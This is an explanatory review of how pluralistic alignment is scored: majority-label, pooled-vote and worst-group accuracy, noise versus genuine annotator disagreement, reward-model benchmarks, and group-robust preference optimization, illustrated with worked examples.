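# Metrics for pluralistic alignment: majority accuracy, minority preservation and training stability

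## What is measured, and the terms needed to follow it

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train AI models that reflect the differing values of many people instead of one averaged preference. It began as a criticism of the usual way of training chatbots, in which developers collect people's judgments of a language model's answers and train the model towards the answers people liked. Where people disagree, developers mostly treat the disagreement as noise around one right answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argued that the disagreement is useful information, and it introduced much of the field's vocabulary. Methods that claim to respect disagreement need a score. A model can do perfectly on the obvious one, how often it agrees with most people, and still fail the same few people every time they differ from the rest.

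### From votes to a trained model

The basic data are preference comparisons, in which one person reads a prompt and two model responses and picks the better response. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, people judge the model's outputs. Second, if several people judged the same output, the developers merge their judgments. Third, the developers use the judgments to train a reward model, which can score any response. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until it tends to produce responses with higher scores.

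A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability.

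Suppose three people prefer response A and two prefer B. If all five votes go into the data, the best fit gives A a 60% chance of being preferred, which is a lead of about 0.41. If the developers first replace the five votes with one majority label, the data no longer include the two votes for B, and training raises A's lead as far as the rest of the data allow. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent deployments replace individual votes with a majority label before training.

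Training on every vote, rather than on majority labels, also amounts to choosing a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a freely adjustable reward for each response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. This favours responses nearly everyone finds acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Training on majority labels instead ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests a response wins.

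Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It gives each response a score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward:

$$s(x, y) = \beta\,\bigl(\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

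Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training produces y, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, and β controls how closely training holds the model to its start. The score rises as a response becomes likelier than it was before training. If a person chose y_w and rejected y_l, the loss for that comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l))}}$$

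and training minimises its average over all comparisons. This is Bradley–Terry again, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. A tester can therefore read a choice, and a probability, off a DPO model just as off a reward model, and accuracy means the same thing for both.

Coyne argues that the right way to merge votes depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the designers, a split vote is mostly error and a single label is enough. If they are a sample of a community whose standards the designers want to know, the vote share is the result to report. If they hold some delegated authority to decide, majority rule is a reasonable default but still needs a moral argument. To test how merging affects the trained model, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, fine-tuned on the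 same ratings merged in five ways and measured the drop in toxicity. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, picking one rating at random by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039. The smaller drop with unanimous items may partly come from having less training data.

### Three aims

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable ideas, sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective the user names. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

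*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates all three aims with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets. Under the Overton aim, a good response covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and leaving access as it is, and the test is how many of the views people actually hold appear in it. The survey adds a check on validity, since a model could otherwise score well by inventing views. Under the steerable aim, the user might ask the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and the test is whether the response does so. Under the distributional aim, if 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, the model's answers should fall in those proportions, and the test is the distance between the model's shares and the residents' shares.

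A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. A perfectly distributional model might tell one resident in five to keep the streets as they are and mention nothing else, which is useless to somebody who wanted to see the debate. Researchers therefore have to choose the aim before the metric. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) targets steerability and reports accuracy for each persona the model should represent. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes the distributional aim and uses data on how people's values are distributed across the answers to each question. Wu and Bodhwani counted 29 papers that were specific enough about aim and population to classify. These yielded 18 entries for the distributional aim, 16 for the steerable aim and only 4 for the Overton aim.

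Preference comparisons suit some of the three aims better than others. Accuracy on a group's votes is a natural test of steering towards that group, and a model's predicted probability can be compared with the actual vote share. But a choice between two responses does not show whether either covers the range of views, so somebody has to examine the text to find out.

### Three meanings of "minority"

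Wu and Bodhwani also insist that a claim of pluralistic alignment state whose preferences define success. This is difficult when the claim concerns minorities, because researchers use "minority" for three different sets of people.

"Minority" often means a demographic group. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a separate model to each group's safety labels and compared it with a model of the majority-vote labels. Most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some items the majority had called safe. Demographic groups are practical to use because a survey can identify their members in advance. How much membership reveals about taste depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, finds that race, gender, age and politics influence labels on socially charged tasks but do not consistently explain differences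 on tasks such as judging sentiment or word similarity.

"Minority" can also mean a hidden cluster of people with similar tastes, whoever they happen to be. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, model the population this way. Its overall preference is a sum of each cluster's preference, weighted by the cluster's share:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

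where η(u) is the share of cluster u. If three-fifths of people always choose A and two-fifths always choose B, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 60%, and a single reward model fitted to everyone's votes learns the 60% without learning that there are two camps.

Such clusters need not match demographic groups. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, grouped 348 people by how they had labelled English tweets. The resulting clusters labelled 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets as sexist. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and country did not individually predict a person's cluster, though the researchers did not test combinations, which might do better. The study also used labels on tweets rather than choices between chatbot responses. For chatbots, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*,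 studied 1,396 people's ratings of model responses and found stable individual differences in how much they rewarded features such as length. However, with a median of six conversations per person, any one person's tastes were hard to estimate.

Finally, the minority may be whoever loses the vote on one comparison. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses this definition for hate-speech labels, where three people judged each post. On disputed posts, about 30% of the models' predictions matched a minority annotator. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) applies the same definition to ratings of language-model responses and identifies contested items by the share of annotators who did not choose the majority label. This minority is easy to count, but its members may change from one item to the next. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that a 2–1 split could be the result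 of one person misreading the post.

Anonymous votes can't distinguish a lasting camp from a run of slips, even with better statistics. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall lean. A 60/40 split could come from two camps with firm and opposite views, or from a population in which everybody wavers and picks A 60% of the time. In both cases, two different people disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the two cases, because people in firm camps never contradict themselves, while waverers do so 48% of the time. The gap between how often different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves equals half of what the paper calls persistent disagreement, the variance between people in their average answer. A third possibility is that many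 people have no preference and guess because the form requires an answer, which letting them abstain would reveal. The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent given that person's tastes, which would not hold for someone who remembers their first answer.

### Five people, one hundred comparisons

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Five people judge the same 100 comparisons. All five agree on 60, and they split 3–2 on the other 40, with the same two people dissenting each time. The model being scored always picks the majority answer.

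| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label accuracy: share of comparisons on which the model picks the response most annotators chose | 100 of 100 comparisons | 100% |
| Pooled-vote accuracy: share of all individual votes the model predicts correctly | (60 × 5 + 40 × 3) of 500 votes | 84% |
| Minority accuracy: share of the two dissenters' own votes the model predicts correctly | 60 of 100 votes each | 60% |

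The model predicts the dissenters' preferences with 60% accuracy, above the 50% expected from random guessing, but it is wrong on every comparison where they disagree with the others.

If the dissent instead rotates so that each of the five people loses the vote 16 times, majority-label accuracy is still 100% and pooled-vote accuracy is still 84%, but accuracy for each person is now 84% and no pair is badly served. Distinguishing the two situations requires data that record who cast which vote, because the first two scores are the same in both.

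People can reasonably disagree about how to score the model in the original case. Some would score its agreement with the majority, since a model that must give one answer does best to give the one most people prefer. Others would score each group separately and judge the model by its worst-group accuracy, here 60%. Still others want a score for how well the model reflects the disagreement on the 40 split comparisons. They object to using accuracy there because it depends only on which response the model favours, so a model that gives the majority answer a 60% chance scores the same as one that gives it 99%, although only the 60% matches how people voted.

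All of these figures describe one trained model. They may change if the model is trained again with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as starting weights and data order. Training stability is how little a score changes between such runs, and it is assessed separately for each score. Suppose a second run sides with the dissenters on 10 of the 40 split comparisons. Pooled-vote accuracy falls from 84% to 82%, while the dissenters' accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. A researcher who checked only the pooled figure would call the method stable and miss the larger change.

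"Stable" has other uses in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO stable because its training runs smoothly compared with reinforcement learning. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) claims "superior alignment stability" for its method, as well as higher preference accuracy and better preservation of minority preferences. It tests accuracy on comparisons where annotators largely agree (consensus accuracy). For contested comparisons, it uses a Probability Deviation Score (PDS), which is highest when the model gives each response a 50% chance. It is debatable whether such a score reflects a minority's own preferences at all.

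The three views differ on four questions. The first is how often a good majority score hides failure for minorities, since there would be little need for the other scores if this were rare. The second is whether anyone can measure minority performance reliably, given how few votes a small group casts. The third is whether the reported results hold when researchers repeat the training. The fourth is how much serving minorities better worsens results for the majority, if at all.

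## The case for scoring against the majority preference

A deployed model usually has to give one answer. A platform either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a chatbot gives each question a single response. If three people in five prefer response A, a model that always gives A satisfies more of them than one that gives B or alternates between the two. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, point out that a model could reproduce the spread of opinion perfectly and still perform badly for its users, because somebody eventually has to turn that spread into one decision.

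Single votes are also unreliable, and majority labels filter out some of the error. Suppose a comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently picks it 80% of the time. One vote is then right 80% of the time, a majority of three 90%, and a majority of five 94%. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, built a training method on the premise that some recorded votes are wrong. It compares each vote with the model's current preference and, depending on the result, trains on the vote, trains on its reverse, or treats the comparison as a near-tie and reduces its influence. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its mean win rate against ordinary DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. This result is consistent with preference data containing a lot of noise. It doesn't show that every vote the method overrode was a mistake, because a vote from someone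 who consistently disagrees with the majority can also contradict the model's preference.

Finally, a field needs a common score to compare methods. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, opposes aggregation but fairly presents the case for it, which is that current models already serve hundreds of millions of people well enough, and that shared standards of behaviour make it possible to audit models and hold developers to account. Gârbacea replies that overall satisfaction hides variation between users, and that developers could keep rules on safety and accuracy universal while letting style vary. This is a good argument for building personalized models, but it is less helpful for choosing between two methods that each produce one model for everybody.

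Rankings based on a common score can be fairly robust, at least when few models compete. Jha (*Whose Gold?*, 2026) ranked six models by experts' labels and then by crowd workers' labels and got the same order. On a ten-model leaderboard, however, Jha estimates that the switch would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank.

### Three ways to count

Number the test comparisons 1 to N. On comparison i, annotators cast nᵢ votes, vᵢⱼ is the j-th of them, Mᵢ is the response most of them chose, and fᵢ is the model's pick. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Then

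$$\text{majority-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i = M_i]$$

$$\text{pooled-vote accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_i = v_{ij}]}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Consensus accuracy needs one more quantity, the share mᵢ of votes that went to the majority response. The researcher picks a threshold τ, such as 80%, and keeps only the set C of comparisons where mᵢ is at least τ:

$$\text{consensus accuracy} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}[f_i = M_i]$$

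Suppose an imperfect model in the five-person example picks the majority answer on 57 of the 60 unanimous comparisons and 24 of the 40 split ones. Its majority-label accuracy is 81%, its pooled-vote accuracy is 78%, and its consensus accuracy is 95%. On an easier test set, with 90 unanimous comparisons and 10 split ones, the same error rates would give it a majority-label accuracy of 91.5%. Majority-label accuracy therefore means little without a description of the test items.

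The majority label can depend on how ties are broken. In the MultiPref dataset, which Jha analysed, two experts and two crowd workers judged each comparison, and the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. When two voters disagree, there is no majority, so a tie-breaking rule determines the label. Experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule.

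### The ceiling on individual votes

However good a model is, disagreement limits how many individual votes it can predict. Suppose a share mᵢ of people backs the majority answer on comparison i. A model that gives everyone the majority answer matches mᵢ of the votes, and one that gives the other answer matches 1 − mᵢ, which is no larger. Randomizing doesn't help. If the model picks the majority answer with probability q, it matches on average

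$$q\,m_i + (1-q)(1-m_i) \le m_i$$

Averaging over comparisons, with equal numbers of votes on each, gives

$$\text{pooled-vote accuracy} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

In the five-person example, the ceiling is (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.6) / 100, or 84%, which is what the always-majority model scored. A distributional model that gave the majority answer 60% of the time on the split comparisons would match 52% of votes there and about 81% overall. It would score lower than the always-majority model despite doing exactly what it was designed to do. The ceiling applies only to models that give everyone the same answer. A model that was told who was asking could give the two dissenters the answers they prefer and reach 100%.

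Estimating the ceiling takes more votes than most datasets have. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimate from n independent votes as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of the population that prefers a response. With p at 60% and five votes, the standard deviation is 22 percentage points, and the sample's majority preference differs from the population's 32% of the time. A majority of five therefore filters noise well only when people mostly agree. Small samples also make the ceiling look too high. When the population is evenly split, the true ceiling is 50%, but the estimate from three votes averages 75% because at least two of the three always agree.

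### Separating noise from disagreement

A low ceiling could come from people holding different views or clicking carelessly. Gordon and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in 2021, mainly for classifiers that judge online content. They proposed comparing a model with each person's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

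Their method, disagreement deconvolution, starts from people who labelled the same item twice. Let p be the chance that a label is not the annotator's primary one. Two labels from one person differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of self-disagreement is r = 2p(1 − p), and therefore

$$p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

Few annotators label the same item more than once, so Gordon and colleagues pooled the repeated labels from items with similar vote splits. Their main dataset, Jigsaw, contains 1.8 million online comments that annotators labelled as toxic or not. On comments where 55% to 60% of votes went one way, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives p = 17.6%.

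The next step corrects the vote shares. With two options, an observed share s of votes mixes primary labels with flips, and solving for the share s* of primary labels gives

$$s^* = \frac{s - p}{1 - 2p}$$

with any negative result set to zero. A 6–4 vote becomes roughly 65–35. Finally, the researchers draw a new set of labels for each item from the corrected shares, and score the model against those. If the 40 split comparisons in the five-person example had the same flip rate, the ceiling would rise only from 84% to about 86%.

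Gordon and colleagues applied this to an imaginary model that always gives the majority answer, and so scores perfectly against majority labels.

| Task | Measure | Against raw votes | After removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in context | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
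| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a model rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Jigsaw, a model that always predicts the majority label lost 0.303 when the test switched from majority labels to raw votes. Removing the noise from annotators flipping their own labels recovered 0.037 of that loss when flips were estimated from repeated labels, and 0.109 when they were estimated from patterns across annotators. By either estimate, most of the loss came from stable disagreement between annotators. A real Jigsaw classifier fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

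The correction is imperfect. Some Jigsaw annotators had labelled the same comment three or more times, which allowed a direct check. In those cases, the method moved accuracy only 27% of the way towards the figure based on people's most frequent labels. Some of the remaining disagreement is therefore probably noise too, and the adjusted scores are somewhat too low. The results are also not evidence against aiming for the majority, because each annotator still has one vote, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the largest group correctly is the most efficient way to raise the adjusted score.

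Later work on chatbots has found similar limits. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) reported in *RewardBench* that disagreement between annotators capped accuracy on older preference datasets at 60% to 70%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) extends the idea of retesting. It proposes checking whether a person's choice also stays the same when the wording changes or the responses are swapped, and treating only consistent differences between people as differences in preference. Some evidence also suggests that majority labels discard more than noise. In the toxicity experiments of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, keeping every rating worked better than dropping the outvoted ones. Dropping them should have helped if they were mostly errors.

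### How reward-model benchmarks keep score

Benchmark designers have mostly avoided the ceiling by choosing items that have a right answer. Each item in RewardBench has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and most pairs have a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and guessing would yield 50%. This is calculated the same way as majority-label accuracy, but with verified answers instead of majority votes.

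Lambert and colleagues then combine five sections. Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety they use a micro average, so every prompt counts equally. They weight Reasoning so that mathematics and code count the same. The fifth section, Prior Sets, consists of older preference data, and partly because of its noise they give it half weight. The best model at the time scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five, so its total was

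$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

Without Prior Sets, where people disagree most, it would have been 90.8.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. In five of its six domains, the model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. A model that beats any single wrong response 90% of the time would succeed on only about 73% of these prompts if its errors were independent. The prompts are also new and harder, and models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The final score is a macro average, so all six domains count equally even though they range from 102 to 495 prompts. The top model scored 84.1, but would have scored 88.7 if domains were weighted by number of prompts.

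The sixth domain, Ties, is the only one not scored by plain accuracy. It has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves this domain out because it doesn't fit a test of picking one best response, which cuts the benchmark from 1,865 cases to 1,763. In Malik and colleagues' results, dropping Ties widens the gap between the top two models from 2.0 points to 4.2.

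These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about contested preferences. For safety prompts, Malik and colleagues deliberately stayed conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accuracy rule to pairs of generally good responses of which only one meets a particular user's stated needs. The best scores ranged from 72% to 76%, depending on the topic. In the main test, the models did not see the user's profile, so they could succeed only where the user's needs overlapped with what people generally like.

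In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead used 16,038 ordinary votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The highest accuracy they recorded was 68.6%. This figure is hard to judge because each comparison had only one vote, so the data don't show how far people would have agreed.

### Strength of feeling and confidence

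All three accuracies depend only on which response the model ranks higher, so they don't measure how much people care or how confident the model is. If three people slightly prefer A and gain one unit of benefit each from it, while two strongly prefer B and gain five each, A wins the vote 3–2 but B does more good in total, 10 units against 3.

Defenders of majority accuracy can answer that this is a fault of the data. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical voting percentages but differ in which response benefits them more overall, so a score built only from those percentages can't tell them apart. Let η measure how sharply people's choices respond to differences in benefit. If each person contributes one comparison and η is large, every rule for choosing responses can, in the worst case, fall short of the best achievable benefit by a factor of about η/2. This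 is because the more reliably people pick the response they prefer, the less we can infer from their votes about how strongly they prefer it. Collecting two comparisons per person would help under some conditions, but switching from majority accuracy to another score on the same pooled votes would not.

The complaint about confidence is harder to dismiss. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that training on merged labels makes reward models overconfident in the cases where people disagree, although their own evidence comes from only one hate-speech dataset and one older type of model.

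One reply is that a well-calibrated reward model may not make much difference to what users see. Reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and one has a reward 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60/40 split in preferences. If training weights reward ten times as heavily as staying close to the starting model, the majority response ends up with 98% of the probability. The chatbot then gives nearly everyone the majority answer, even though the reward model matched the split exactly.

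Frick and colleagues provide the best empirical evidence for scoring against the majority preference. They used nine reward models to train separate copies of the same language model with DPO, then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting models. Of the scores computed on human preference data, a reward model's plain accuracy best predicted how well its trained language model performed. It predicted performance better than confidence scores did, and rank correlations had almost no predictive value. The choice of test items also seems to matter, since among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

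This supports accuracy as a practical tool, with two reservations. First, the outcome that Frick and colleagues predicted was itself a pooled vote, so the experiment shows only that accuracy on the crowd's votes predicts what the crowd will like. Second, their training data recorded which response in each pair the reward model ranked higher but not the size of the reward gap, so the reward model's confidence had little chance to affect the language model. Reinforcement learning does use the size of the gap, and Frick and colleagues caution that their findings might not carry over to it.

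Their results also give a reason not to report only an average. Accuracy predicted the human votes best, with a correlation of 0.80, when they measured it near each reward model's weakest category of prompt. Those categories were subjects such as coding and mathematics, not groups of people, but the researchers suggest a general explanation, which is that a language model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

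## The case for scoring each group and judging by the worst served

On the egalitarian view, a model that reliably fails an identifiable group of people is not pluralistic, whatever its average score. Egalitarians treat accuracy as a good that a model distributes among its users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) made the argument for machine learning in general, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls. Under Rawls's difference principle, the fairest arrangement is the one in which the worst-off group does best. Rawls also thought such an arrangement would last, because minorities could consent to it and would have reason to sustain it.

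Egalitarians distrust averages because a model can score well on average while completely failing a small enough group. Even a model that matches the whole population perfectly can be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is exactly right about the population, where 50% choose A, but wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

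### Scores for groups

Suppose the annotators fall into K groups, and let V_g be the set of votes from members of group g. The model's accuracy for that group is

$$a_g = \frac{1}{|V_g|}\sum_{(i,j)\in V_g} \mathbf{1}[f_i = v_{ij}]$$

where, as before, fᵢ is the model's pick on comparison i and vᵢⱼ is one person's vote. The other group scores are built from this one. In the five-person example, with the three who always agree as one group and the two dissenters as another, they come out as follows.

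| Score | Definition | Five-person example |
|---|---|---|
| Minority accuracy | a_g for a smaller group | 60% |
| Worst-group accuracy | the lowest a_g | 60% |
| Gap between groups | the highest a_g minus the lowest | 40 points |
| Macro average | the mean of all a_g, counting each group once | 80% |
| Regret | accuracy of a model trained for group g alone, minus a_g | 40 points for the dissenters, 0 for the rest |

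The regret figures assume that a model trained only on the dissenters' votes would predict them perfectly.

The macro average moves further from pooled-vote accuracy as the minority shrinks. If the dissenters were 5 people in 100, pooled-vote accuracy would be 98% and the macro average would still be 80%, with each dissenter counting 19 times as much as a member of the majority. A gain for one group can still offset a loss to another in the macro average, but not in worst-group accuracy. However, worst-group accuracy depends on a single group, often one with few votes, so chance affects it more.

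Regret is useful because low accuracy doesn't always mean poor service. Some groups are hard to predict because their members disagree with one another. Here is an invented case with two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the shared model | 62% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a model trained for that group alone | 64% | 93% |
| Regret | 2 points | 18 points |

A is the worst-served group when measured by accuracy, but B is when measured by regret. A's members disagree with each other so often that even their own model gets only 64% of their votes right, while B's members mostly agree and the shared model does not reflect their preferences. A developer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would work on A, where accuracy could rise by about 2 points.

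Regret has its own problems. It requires training an extra model for every group, and a group with few votes may get such a poor model that its regret looks small, or even negative. Regret can also be low for a group that is badly served. If the underlying language model handles a group's dialect badly, a model trained for that group will do badly too, so the comparison will show little difference.

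### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group accuracy comes from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a family of training methods that minimise the worst loss over a range of possible data mixes. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. If a majority supplies 90% of that data, ordinary training will make a change that lowers the majority's loss by 0.1 and raises the minority's by 0.5, because the average loss still falls by 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04.

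Hashimoto and colleagues worried that poor results for a group would worsen over time, because users who get poor results tend to leave. The next model then trains on even fewer examples from that group and serves those who remain even worse. In their simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and about equally good results, but small random differences were enough to set off this cycle. In most runs of ordinary training, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

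Their remedy doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It minimises the worst average loss over every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. If every group makes up at least some minimum share of users, the researchers can set that distance wide enough for the robust loss to be an upper limit on every group's loss. In practice, the method picks a threshold η and minimises

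$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\bigr]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example. With η at 1, an example with a loss of 0.5 contributes nothing, one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 0.25, and one with a loss of 3 contributes 4. Training therefore concentrates on whatever the model currently gets most wrong. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested robust training with people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and had 1,000 crowd workers retype tweets with them. In a simulation of the user base over time, based on the workers' answers, robust training raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for the Standard American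 English tweets. The researchers assigned the tweets, so workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

A method that looks for high losses can't distinguish minority preferences from mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that noisy or malicious data can easily resemble a neglected group. This matters for preference data because some votes are mistakes. DRO gives extra weight to the votes the model gets most wrong, the kind that PLC-DPO may reverse or discount.

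Labelling the groups in advance avoids part of this problem, because a stray vote no longer counts as its own group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained large networks to minimise the worst loss among labelled groups, but at first the worst group still did poorly on new examples. Such networks can fit their training data perfectly, so the training loss nearly vanishes for every group and leaves the method nothing to correct. Stronger regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. A large model's worst-group score on its training data is therefore a very poor guide to how well it serves that group on new examples.

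### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied this idea to DPO. (MaxMin-RLHF has the same aim but uses a separate reward model for each cluster of people.) Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, which usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), for instance, GRPO has the model generate several outputs for one prompt and judges each output's reward against the rest, so the "group" is a set of outputs, not of people. The two are easy to confuse because work on diverse preferences also uses the other algorithm, as in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026). The survey *RLHF* (2025) avoids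 the clash by calling Ramesh and colleagues' method GR-DPO, for Group-Robust DPO.

GR-DPO starts from comparisons labelled by group. Write D_g for group g's comparisons. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all of them, and GR-DPO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GR}}(\pi) = \max_{g}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_{g} \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

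The weights α_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the largest weighted average puts all the weight on the worst group. This makes training a contest between the model, which tries to lower the weighted loss, and the weights, which shift to raise it. With N comparisons in total and N_g from group g, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a comparison at random, so that larger groups come up more often, and compute the model's loss ℓ on it.
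2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by exp(η N ℓ / N_g), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on the comparison, scaling the update by N α_g / N_g.

The factor N / N_g cancels out group size. A group with a fifth of the data comes up a fifth of the time, but each of its comparisons counts five times as much. This leaves the effect of the losses. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.4 and 0.8, and η is 0.5. After five steps, the weights are roughly 27% and 73%, and the second group keeps gaining weight until its loss falls to the level of the first.

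Ramesh and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model's worst-group loss can be from the best possible when the loss is convex, such as when only the model's last layer is trained. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T training steps. It grows with the square root of the ratio of the whole dataset's size to the smallest group's, so it is about three times as large when the smallest group has 1% of the data as when it has 10%.

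In GR-DPO, the prompt names the group, so the model can give different groups different answers. Groups compete for training effort, but not over which answer the model gives. Good results for GR-DPO are therefore weak evidence about the harder case in which everybody gets the same response.

The first tests used two artificial groups with different tastes, 300 comparisons, and 20 random seeds. Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with importance sampling, a simpler method that weights each comparison inversely to the size of its group. They also tested GR-IPO, a variant that replaces the DPO loss with a squared loss that is less prone to overconfidence. In the main setup, both robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss, and their lead was largest when the smaller group was also harder to learn. When the groups differed only in size, importance sampling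 was nearly as good. In one alternative setup, GR-IPO overfitted, and its worst-group error in choosing actions was larger than the ordinary version's.

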